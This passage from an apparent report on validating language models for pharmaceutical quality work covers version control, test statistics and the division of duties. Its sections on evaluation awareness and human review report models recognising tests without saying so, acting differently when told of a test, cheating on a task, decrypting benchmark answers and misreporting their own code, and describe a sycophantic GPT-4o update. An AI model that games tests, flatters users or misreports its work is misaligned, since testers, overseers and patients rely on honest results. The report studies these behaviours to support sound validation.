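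| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts | The first phase covers that run only |
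| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The insides of models, to help monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

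Assessors inside the developer can examine things that a customer's tests would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is insufficient, partly because many risks depend on the developer's procedures and controls. PIC/S makes the same argument for examining how a supplier built its software. Outside reviewers can also find faults in the developer's reasoning. METR (2026) judged that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

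Redactions are a bigger obstacle for a drug company, because it has to show its evidence to inspectors. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A drug company is unlikely to be shown evidence that a parliamentary committee could not see.

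The assessors also address different questions from those a drug company would ask. None of the work announced at OpenAI covers errors in laboratory reports, warnings to customers before a model changes, or lists of known faults. The laboratory could cite these assessments as evidence that OpenAI accepts some outside scrutiny, but could not use them in place of a supplier audit.

A shared audit for customers would still be possible. Drug companies could jointly appoint an auditor to examine how a developer tests new versions, records faults and notifies customers. The auditor could give these companies a fuller report than the public one, under a confidentiality agreement that allowed them to show it to inspectors. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Customers would therefore also benefit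 from agreeing on the questions an audit should answer. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. A customer audit would need a similar standard for what it covers.

### Fixed versions and retirement dates

Even a perfect audit would describe the model only as it was on the day of the audit. One clause of Draft Annex 22 would therefore require a company to put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before using the model. The company would have to document every later change to any of these, decide whether to retest the model, and justify any decision not to. A second clause would require effective measures to detect unauthorised changes to the model. The draft would keep language models out of critical uses,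 but these two clauses are a reasonable standard for the laboratory's other uses.

To follow them with a hosted model, the laboratory must first know which version it is using. Providers often offer two kinds of name. A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to one saved version, while the general name "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Version pinning means using the dated name, so the laboratory moves to a newer model only when it chooses to.

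Pinning works until the provider retires the version. The main providers' published terms in 2025 differed a good deal:

- Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.
- OpenAI published shutdown dates for each model. It gave three months' notice for the preview of GPT-4.5, less than two months after releasing it.
- Google offered stable versions of its Gemini models, as well as names ending in "latest", which it could point to a new model after two weeks' notice by email.
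- Microsoft kept generally available OpenAI models on its cloud for at least a year. Customers could refuse automatic upgrades, but their systems would then stop working when the version retired.
- Amazon promised at least a year's availability on its Bedrock service and six months' notice.

Suppose the laboratory needs 90 days to test and approve a new version. With 60 days' notice, it would have to stop using its system for a month or use a version it had not finished testing. Six months' notice would be enough, but if each version lasted only a year, the laboratory would spend about a quarter of its time revalidating. A laboratory database, by comparison, often stays in use for a decade. The laboratory should therefore try to put a minimum version lifetime and notice period in its contract, since a provider can revise a policy that appears only on its website.

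A dated name does not always guarantee that the model stays the same either. In May 2025, Google released an improved preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, redirected the previous preview's dated name to it, and told developers that they did not need to do anything to get the better model. A laboratory that had tested the March version would then have had a different model under the same name. Google had labelled both versions as previews, and a regulated company should probably avoid previews for this reason.

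### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users of ready-made chat products usually have less control over which model version they use than API customers do. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. People posted examples in which it praised absurd business plans and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication.

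OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases was specifically for sycophancy.

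OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. A laboratory whose chemists used ChatGPT would have experienced three changes in less than a week: the update, the new prompt and the return to the earlier model. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

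Sycophancy could easily matter to the laboratory. A chemist who suspected a diluted sample might ask the model whether dilution explained a failed test, and a sycophantic model would be more likely to agree. The chemist might then treat its answer as independent support. The laboratory would have no reason to recheck reports that relied on such answers if it did not know the model had changed.

API customers who had pinned a dated version of GPT-4o kept the model they had tested, so the incident is a strong argument for pinning. It is also a strong argument for asking developers about their release procedures. A drug company's auditor would want to know who could stop a release if the standard tests looked good but the expert testers had doubts. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was not quantitative,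 and would announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI made a larger change in August 2025 with little warning. When it launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying users after complaints.

### Measured differences between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The March version was right about whether a number was prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. GPT-3.5 improved on this task over the same period, so a deployer could not have assumed that newer versions were generally better or worse.

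Even a minor change in a model's style can break a deployer's system. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could remove the marks in seconds, but software that passed the code straight to another program would have stopped working.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the first version of this research, which had tested only prime numbers. They found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", whatever the number. The model's behaviour had changed, but there was little evidence that it had lost an ability. This distinction matters to anyone studying AI progress, but less to a deployer, whose users receive the wrong answer either way.

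Hosted models can also give worse answers even when the developer has not changed the weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes server faults that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's own tests did not catch the problems users were reporting.

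A deployer can look for such changes by asking the model the same test questions every day. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a daily set of 50 questions has about a 33% chance of including at least one affected request (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). With 200 questions, the chance is about 80%. Even then, the deployer would notice the fault only if the affected answer was visibly worse. Daily tests are therefore useful for finding large changes, but they cannot replace notice from the supplier.

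Some requests may also go to a different model than the one the deployer selected. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the benchmark scores it cites for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are for deployed systems with fallbacks, where another model can answer instead of the main one. A laboratory that uses such a system should ask when the fallback is used and whether each response identifies the model that wrote it. Otherwise, the laboratory could test one model and unknowingly receive some of its reports from another.

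### Open weights as a remedy

A laboratory that runs open weights can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Before each use, it can calculate a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, and compare it with the original checksum. If anyone has altered the weights, the two codes will almost certainly differ. This check would meet the draft Annex 22 clause on detecting unauthorised changes more directly than a provider's promise could.

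The laboratory would lose little capability by using an open model. Closed models lead open ones by about four months on average, according to estimates that Mozilla collects, and drafting a report probably does not require the newest model. The laboratory could also keep unpublished results inside the company.

But the laboratory would have to do the maintenance that the provider of a hosted model normally does. It would need suitable hardware, security updates, filters, backups and people who understand the software that runs the model. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single specialised chip. A trillion-parameter model would take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before it processed any text. The laboratory would also have to treat updates to the surrounding software as changes, because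 they can slightly alter the model's calculations.

Keeping a model version fixed also preserves its faults. If researchers found that a certain phrase made the model ignore its instructions, the developer could correct its hosted copy for every customer at once. The laboratory, running its own fixed copy, would have to find out about the problem on its own, then add a filter or install a newer version and test the result. Drug companies face this choice when a supplier stops supporting old software. Some keep using the old version, disconnected from the internet, because replacing it would mean validating the system again.

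Open weights do not provide the missing evidence about how the developer built the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' index, below the overall average. Under the AI Act, developers who release models under free licences are also exempt from giving system builders the Article 53 documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The laboratory could run any test on an open-weight model, but it might know even less about the developer's own testing than an API customer would.

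A laboratory that does not want to run its own servers could pay a cloud company to host a fixed copy of an open-weight model. The cloud company could agree by contract to keep the weights and software unchanged, give notice of any update and accept audits. If the company raised its prices or closed the service, the laboratory could move the same weights to another host but would have to check the new installation. Many cloud companies already have drug makers as customers and are used to their supplier assessments. For a use that has to stay stable for several years, this seems better than a closed model with a one-year lifetime, provided the laboratory tests the model thoroughly enough to make up for what its developer has not disclosed.

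## Whether a deployer can test a generative system to a fixed standard

A deployer that cannot rely fully on the developer's evidence has to produce its own. Under both the GAMP tiers and the FDA's use-based method, the buyer finally tests the system and decides whether it is good enough, and drug companies normally set the criteria before they see the results. This works well for ordinary software, because a program that calculates one average correctly will almost certainly calculate the next one correctly. A language model may draft one report correctly and get the next one wrong, so the deployer has to estimate how often its system fails.

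### What draft Annex 22 asks of a test

Most of the draft Annex 22 that PIC/S published concerns testing. Companies may also consider its principles when they use language models for non-critical work, so it is reasonable to judge the laboratory's drafting system against them.

Before testing, a specialist in the process describes the inputs the model will receive, including rare ones, and divides them into subgroups, for example by site, equipment or type of defect. The specialist also sets the pass marks, which can differ between subgroups. The company then approves a test plan and must investigate and justify any departure from it, including a failure to use all the test data.

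The table applies the main requirements to the laboratory. Drapeau raises several of the difficulties, arguing that the draft's controls rely on properties that foundation models may lack.

| Requirement in the draft | What the laboratory can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Representative test data, with all subgroups and rare variations | Sample past investigations from every site and type of test | Free text can vary in ways nobody has listed |
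| Verified correct answers | Have several chemists establish each cause independently | Some failures never get a definite cause |
| Test data that nobody used to develop the model | Use investigations that began after the developer released the model | The laboratory cannot search the developer's training data for older ones |
| Enough cases for adequate statistical confidence | Calculate the number it needs | It may not have that many |
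| Performance at least as good as the process it replaces | Measure the chemists' own error rate | Most companies have never measured it |
| A confidence score, with doubtful cases marked "undecided" | Send doubtful cases to a chemist | A model can give a high probability to a false statement |
| A record of what influenced each decision | Require the draft to cite the results it relies on | A model's account of its reasons may not match how it reached the answer |

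The requirement to perform as well as the existing process partly answers Lenz's question about how a company should set its pass marks. Under the draft, the laboratory could accept no more wrong causes than its chemists produce now, which it could measure by having chemists work through the test cases without the model. If they named the wrong cause 5% of the time, the model could be wrong no more than 5% of the time, which is far easier to prove than a limit of 0.1%. But a laboratory with careless chemists would have an easier test, so the existing error rate should be a minimum standard, not the only one.

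Drapeau's objection to confidence scores is right for free text, where the probabilities describe which words are likely to come next. It is weaker if the software limits the model to 12 approved causes and "undetermined". If the supplier discloses the probabilities, the laboratory could then compare the probability the model gives each cause with how often that cause is correct. If answers above 90% were nearly always right, the laboratory could send only the rest to a chemist. It would have to choose this threshold on one set of cases and test it on another.

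### How many clean results are enough

The draft does not say how much statistical confidence is adequate. A common choice is 95%, and the calculation is short if the test finds no failures. Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of cases, and a failure on one case does not make a failure on another any more likely. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

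(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

With 300 clean results, the laboratory could therefore claim only that the system fails less than 1% of the time. A company that used such a system 50,000 times could still get up to 500 errors. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the laboratory would need about 3,000 clean results. A single error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so one error in 3,000 cases would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.16%.

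A good system can easily fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. The laboratory would be tempted to fix whatever went wrong and rerun the same cases. PIC/S's draft requires the laboratory to record how many times it has used each set of test data, which at least makes repeated attempts visible.

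Few laboratories have thousands of suitable cases. If this one investigates 200 failed tests a year, it will need 18 months to collect 300 new cases and 15 years to collect 3,000. The developer might retire a hosted model before even the smaller test was complete. The draft also applies its sample-size requirement to each subgroup. If the 300 cases were split equally among six types of test, 50 clean results for one type would only put an upper bound of about 6% on its failure rate.

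The laboratory could try to get more trials from the same 300 reports by counting each figure copied from the database separately. If each report contains 20 such figures and all 6,000 are correct, the error rate is limited to 0.05% per figure, provided that errors are independent. Errors within a report are probably related, because a model that misreads one column of a table may get every figure in it wrong. Running each case ten times has the same weakness. The laboratory could also have another model invent new cases, but the draft advises against generated test data and requires a full justification for using it.

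The formula also assumes that the laboratory catches every failure. If the chemists scoring the test catch only 80% of wrong answers, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), or 1.25% for 300 cases. The draft's requirement for carefully verified answers therefore matters as much as the number of cases.

### New inputs and familiar test cases

A test puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for cases like those in the test. Suppose the laboratory tests its system on reports from one site and then lets a second site use it. If the failure rate is 1% at the first site and 10% at the second, and the second site writes a fifth of the reports, the overall rate is 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). The original test can't detect this increase, however many reports from the first site it included.

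This happened to the company that used a model trained at a sterile site to rate deviations at a packaging site. According to Bhandari, the company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on. The draft would also have companies regularly check whether inputs still resemble those they planned for. A gradual change in how chemists describe a failure is harder to notice than a change in equipment or product range.

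Test results are also misleading if the model has already seen the answers. Drapeau considers it impossible to prove that a foundation model's training data did not include a company's test cases or documents much like them. This is true of older documents, especially published ones. But the laboratory can follow one of the draft's suggestions and collect its own test cases only after training has finished, because a model cannot have learned from investigations that had not yet happened. The laboratory must then keep the model version fixed and leave out of the test the 400 past reports it used for fine-tuning.

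Models with search tools can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of models' ability to find obscure information on the web. Some of its answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and public code. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

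The laboratory's system searches earlier reports but not the web. If those reports include the finished report on a test case, the system can copy the cause from it. The laboratory would have to remove such reports before testing, along with any later documents that mention them. If 200 of its 300 cases had such a leak, only the other 100 would be evidence about new failures, and the limit would be 3% instead of 1%.

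Engineers can cause a similar problem without giving the model any answers. If they rewrite the prompt whenever a case goes wrong and then repeat the test, they will end up with a prompt that suits those 300 cases. The final test needs cases that nobody has used to improve the system. The draft also tries to keep people who have seen the test data from working on the model, which may be hard for a small laboratory. It makes an exception for anyone who works alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

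### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use without being programmed to, whereas ordinary software behaves differently in a test only if somebody has programmed it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

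Whether a model says it is being tested can depend on how researchers ask. When asked about the likely motive behind tasks from two benchmarks based on realistic work, GPT-5.4 nearly always said it was practical. When asked where the same conversations came from, it usually said a test. Li and colleagues measured only what models can recognise when asked, which they treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

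A deployer cannot rely on a model to say when it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Choosing a Chinese open-weight model would not avoid the problem for long. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

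It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they compared did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

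A newer model seems more sensitive to the mention of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the result tentative because the research took only a couple of days. The result also covers only one task and one added line, which peralice chose from earlier experiments as the most telling change.

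Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 also suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a reviewing model judged awareness of a test to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

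OpenAI's models behaved worse in tests, so a deployer cannot correct its results by assuming that models always behave better in them. It can describe the results more narrowly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. For example, the laboratory might write that the system named no wrong causes in 300 past investigations submitted through its normal software, without claiming that the system is 99% reliable.

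The laboratory has an advantage over people who test for deception or sabotage because it can use real work as test cases. The most convincing test would run the system alongside the chemists on new investigations for several months, without anyone using its drafts. These cases would be representative, too recent to have been in the training data, and hard for the model to distinguish from later use. The test would be slow, however, because the laboratory would still get only 200 cases a year.

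### How organisations test in practice

In *Measuring What Matters*, one of the fuller accounts of testing finished applications, Singapore's government technology agency describes how it tested two public-facing chatbots before release (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025). The team first listed the harms that mattered to a government: offensive content, unqualified advice on subjects such as law or medicine, and political statements. It then sent each chatbot 1,600 basic prompts designed to provoke these harms, and 33,600 harder ones. The testers judged only the output of each complete chatbot, so the results covered its prompts, documents and filters as well as the model.

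The 33,600 harder prompts are not independent trials, because the team made them by applying attack templates to 1,600 basic prompts, with an average of 21 versions of each. If a chatbot had passed every one, a cautious analyst would have counted only the 1,600 basic prompts and claimed a failure rate below 0.19%, not the 0.009% that 33,600 independent trials would support. Even the 0.19% figure would apply only to attacks like those in the test, not to ordinary use, because most members of the public do not attack a chatbot.

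Goh and colleagues do not set a pass mark. They suggest using the first results as a baseline, reading through the failures and deciding what the organisation can tolerate. They warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that an application with a poor score may still be acceptable if other measures protect it, such as making users log in. This advice is sensible for finding and fixing problems, but a drug company that chose its pass mark after seeing the results would struggle to defend it to an inspector.

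They had another model judge the answers, and they recommend checking such a model's scores against human ratings. A deployer without the staff for this could hire a testing firm. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in 2025, paired organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. Such a firm could run the laboratory's tests and check the scoring, but the laboratory's chemists would still have to supply the cases and the correct causes.

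Within the drug industry, Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, propose surrounding the model with controls. Their article appeared in ISPE's magazine. Its seven layers are:

1. checks on inputs, such as rejecting invalid batch numbers
2. retrieval from approved documents
3. careful choice of the model and supplier
4. fine-tuning on examples of correct work
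5. checks on outputs, including comparison of answers from several copies of the model
6. monitoring in use
7. records and explanations of how the system reached its decisions

A company would choose the layers that suit its risks. The aim is to use language models to automate some manufacturing decisions, such as those in batch record review, while missing no more quality problems than the process they replace. *Validating LLMs for GMP*, by Bechmann and Rohani, presents the same framework for document-heavy work, which would include the laboratory's reports.

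The layers could make a system much safer, but Bechmann and Albrechtsen give no figures for how many errors each one catches. Suppose the model makes an error in 1% of reports and two later checks each miss 10% of errors. The share of reports that are still wrong after both checks is 0.01% if the checks miss errors independently, and 0.1% if they miss the same ones. Bechmann and Albrechtsen acknowledge that two language models can share weaknesses, and would use one model to check another only as a supplement.

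Extra layers also don't reduce the number of cases needed to prove that the whole system works. The laboratory would still need 3,000 error-free results to show a final error rate below 0.1%. It could use fewer cases only if it measured the layers separately and knew how their errors were related.

### Human review in place of test evidence

Under draft Annex 22, a company that does less testing because a person makes the final decision must monitor that person's training and performance as for any other manual task. Depending on the risk, it may also have to review every output. Bhandari thinks the monitoring is the harder part, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

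Human review appears to greatly reduce the number of trials needed. The share of reports still wrong after review is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewers miss. The laboratory could show with 300 clean results that the model errs in less than 1% of reports. It could then plant 30 faults in drafts, as in Drapeau's proposal for qualifying a person and a system together. If the chemists found all 30, the same formula would limit the share they miss to 10%. These results would suggest a final error rate below 0.1%, after 330 trials instead of 3,000. The combined confidence would be somewhat lower, at 90% or more, because either limit could be wrong.

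But the multiplication is valid only if the chemists catch real errors as often as planted ones. A planted error may be an altered number that is easy to spot by comparing the draft with the data. A model's own errors are often plausible, and the more plausible they are, the more likely both the model and the chemist are to accept them. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output, makes such errors even harder to catch.

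An automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grader was faulty. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The reviewer was looking for dishonesty, had a warning from the grader and could read the code, but still nearly reached the wrong conclusion. One anecdote cannot establish a detection rate, but a chemist with less time and no warning would probably do worse.

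It is also hard to stay alert for rare errors. If 1% of the laboratory's 200 reports a year contain a wrong cause, that is two a year, and each of the 12 chemists sharing the work would see one about every six years. A chemist who knows that a session contains planted faults will probably search harder than one who has approved a hundred good drafts in a row, just as models may behave differently when they detect a test.

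The laboratory could reduce this difference by planting faults in ordinary work without telling the reviewers which drafts contain them. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted faults and make sure none reached a final record. The laboratory should also count how often reviewers reject correct drafts, since a chemist who rejects every draft will catch every fault. Testing each of 12 chemists on 30 faults would take 360 faults for each version of the system. Pooling the chemists' results would require fewer faults, but could hide one poor reviewer among 11 good ones.

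Reviewing drafts one at a time will miss some errors. At the company Bhandari advised, the quality team reviewed and approved every rating from the deviation tool, and each one looked reasonable. The fault became clear only when somebody compared several months of ratings by site. The laboratory should also compare the causes given in its system's drafts across sites, products and months, and have chemists investigate a sample of failures without seeing the drafts. Bechmann and Albrechtsen recommend a similar comparison between people and the system. A sample of 20 cases a year would be too small to prove a low error rate, but could reveal that a cause chemists often find never appears in the system's drafts.

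To review a draft report properly, a chemist has to check every figure and consider other causes, which may take nearly as long as writing the report. If the laboratory allows only five minutes per draft to save money, it has to measure how many faults its chemists find in that time.

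## How duties could be divided for one deployment

Suppose a drug maker wants a language model to help with deviation reports, which staff write when something departs from an approved procedure. The model could summarise old reports for the person investigating a new deviation. It could also propose the new deviation's root cause, which may determine whether the company sells or destroys a batch. The company could build either system with a prompt alone, with retrieval and tools, or by fine-tuning a model on its past reports.

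Drug companies are already trying similar uses of language models. *Using Large Language Models for Advanced and Flexible Labelling of Protocol Deviations* (Zou, Popko and Gaudio, 2025) describes work at Roche on departures from clinical trial plans. But peer-reviewed validation studies of language models in pharmaceutical quality management are scarce, according to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. Any division of duties for the drug maker's system therefore rests partly on judgement, and the one below is an illustration.

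### What a cloud software vendor supplies

The FDA's guidance for device makers gives an example of a comparable purchase. A manufacturer plans projects and keeps their records in a rented product life cycle management system, which runs on the vendor's computers. A fault could damage a quality record but should not endanger patients. The manufacturer sets up user roles and accounts but does not otherwise change the system.

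The manufacturer first assesses how the vendor develops software, manages quality, protects its systems and keeps them running. The two companies then sign a service agreement on security, data integrity, privacy, availability, change management and business continuity. Whenever the vendor updates the software automatically, it sends the manufacturer a summary of the changes, the tests and the results for the functions named in the agreement. The manufacturer works out whether the changes affect its own use, tests what it needs to and records what it did.

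The vendor's evidence covers how those functions generally work before and after each update. The manufacturer tests the parts that depend on its own setup. It verifies the configuration, has users explore the planning functions without a script, and tests electronic signatures in realistic situations. It also writes an automated test for access controls to rerun after later changes.

A model developer could copy most of this arrangement, but it would struggle with the update summary. A vendor can list its product's functions, and "create a new project" means the same thing to both companies. A foundation model has no separate function for summarising deviation reports, and new weights can change any of its answers. The drug maker would therefore need its own repeatable test, such as running a fixed set of reports with known contents through every new version.

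### The six cases

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes how drug companies usually handle a deviation. Staff record it, classify its severity and contain the immediate problem. Investigators then look for the root cause and propose corrective and preventive actions, which someone who did not investigate the deviation must approve. The company closes the case after checking that the actions worked.

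In the table, R marks entries based on a binding rule. G marks entries based on guidance, a published draft or a regulator's letter, even if it was written for other software. Unmarked entries are proposals. The top row applies to every case, and the other rows list what each case adds. Each root-cause row also includes the duties in the summary row above it.

| Build and use | Developer supplies | Deployer does | What triggers retesting |
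|---|---|---|---|
| All six cases | Documentation of capabilities and limits (R, in the EU); tests for severe hazards (R, for the largest models); a summary of each change and its test results (G); notice before a version retires | States the intended use (G); assesses the developer and signs an agreement (G); checks inputs and outputs (R, in the US) | A new model version (G); a changed prompt or setting (G); a new site or kind of deviation |
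| Prompt only, summary | Known weaknesses in summarising long documents | Tests for omitted and invented facts; has a qualified person check the output (G) | An omission that an investigator finds later |
| Prompt only, root cause | Its tests of reasoning from evidence, with the scoring method | Limits answers to listed causes and "undetermined"; measures investigators' own error rate (G); has the quality unit clear every proposal (G) | A cause that later proves wrong; a new cause on the list |
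| Retrieval and tools, summary | Test results with documents and tools attached | Tests whether the search finds the relevant reports; gives the model read-only access | A new document store, search method or tool |
| Retrieval and tools, root cause | Results of attacks that hide instructions in documents | Blocks changes to batch records; tests the whole chain with planted faults | A new permission or source of text; the loss of a human check |
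| Fine-tuned, summary | Safety tests that the deployer can run itself | Keeps the training reports and new weights under change control (G); repeats the safety tests | Every training run, even on the same data |
| Fine-tuned, root cause | Warnings about training data known to cause harm | Removes reports with doubtful causes; tests on cases left out of training (G); compares the result with the original model | An error found in the training reports |

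### Why summaries still need testing

According to Rombach and colleagues, drafting a first summary from one structured incident report is low-risk enough to automate fully. Summarising many old reports for an investigator is riskier, because the investigator may never look for a report that the summary leaves out.

One of the FDA's examples shows why an omission can be serious. A system for managing faulty products prompts staff to decide whether they need to correct or remove products that have already left the company. Although the system doesn't make the decision, the example rates this function a high process risk because, if it fails, staff might not start a necessary removal. In another example, a manufacturer can rely on the supplier's validation of some reporting functions, along with its own assessment of the supplier and its installation work. But that manufacturer doesn't use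 the reports to inform quality decisions, as an investigator would use the summary.

If staff choose the reports and paste them into the prompt, the company only has to check whether the model omits something from those reports. If a search retrieves the reports instead, it can also miss a whole report. To test for this, the company could take 50 closed investigations that cited related deviations and count how many of those deviations the search finds.

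Fine-tuning seems hardly worthwhile for summaries. The facts should come from the old reports, so training would mainly improve the style. The company would also have to repeat the developer's safety tests, because fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A fine-tuned model might even add a detail that was common in its training reports but absent from the one it is summarising.

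### Why root causes need more

Suppose an inspection machine rejects an unusually high number of vials for containing particles. If the particles come from a worn pump seal, the company should destroy the batch. If the machine is detecting dust on its camera lens instead, the batch may be fit for sale. A model that wrongly attributed the rejections to dust on the lens could lead the company to sell a contaminated medicine.

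The closest measured comparison comes from radiotherapy. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four models the background to 19 published incidents and asked for the root causes. Medical physicists compared the answers with reports by a national panel of experts. Depending on the model, 11% to 61% of the outputs contained fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate information.

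Of the causes that Gemini 2.5 Pro named, about 70% matched the panel's report, but the physicists judged 92% correct, so the panel had evidently not listed every valid cause. If the drug maker scored a model only against its own old reports, it could mark sound answers as wrong. Gemini also missed about a fifth of the causes the panel had listed. All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors. But the incidents were already public, so the models may have seen the panel's conclusions in training.

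Ordinary software can check that the model has picked a cause from the approved list and can stop a case from moving forward without an approval, but it cannot check that the cause is right. Similarly, Rombach and colleagues note that a rule requiring corrective actions to address the root cause would be useful, but that no formal method can verify it. The company would also weaken its separation of duties if it used the same model to propose the cause and to help the approver assess the response.

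Fine-tuning on past reports teaches a model what investigators wrote, whether or not they were right. If investigators blamed operator error in 60% of the reports, a model that always gives that answer will agree with them 60% of the time. The company should therefore count the model's errors separately for each cause and include enough cases of rare causes, which makes the already large samples harder to collect.

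A safer design would have the model collect evidence and leave the investigator to name the cause. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a trial at the company Westermo, where engineers used language models to investigate failures in nightly tests. They valued the log entries the system found even when they rejected its proposed cause. They had trouble interpreting its confidence values, and plausible but wrong conclusions could misdirect an investigation. A team of agents gave no better reports than a single agent, took about three times as long and cost twice as much. The drug maker could start with a single agent that lists the evidence for and against each possible cause. This would still inform the batch decision, but the investigator would have the evidence needed to disagree.

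The entry requiring the quality unit to clear every proposal comes from the FDA's warning letter to Purolea. But according to the law firm AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again*, the rule the FDA cited covers the approval of procedures and specifications. A root cause is neither a procedure nor a specification, so applying the letter to this system is reasonable but goes beyond that rule.

### How each of the four approaches would change the table

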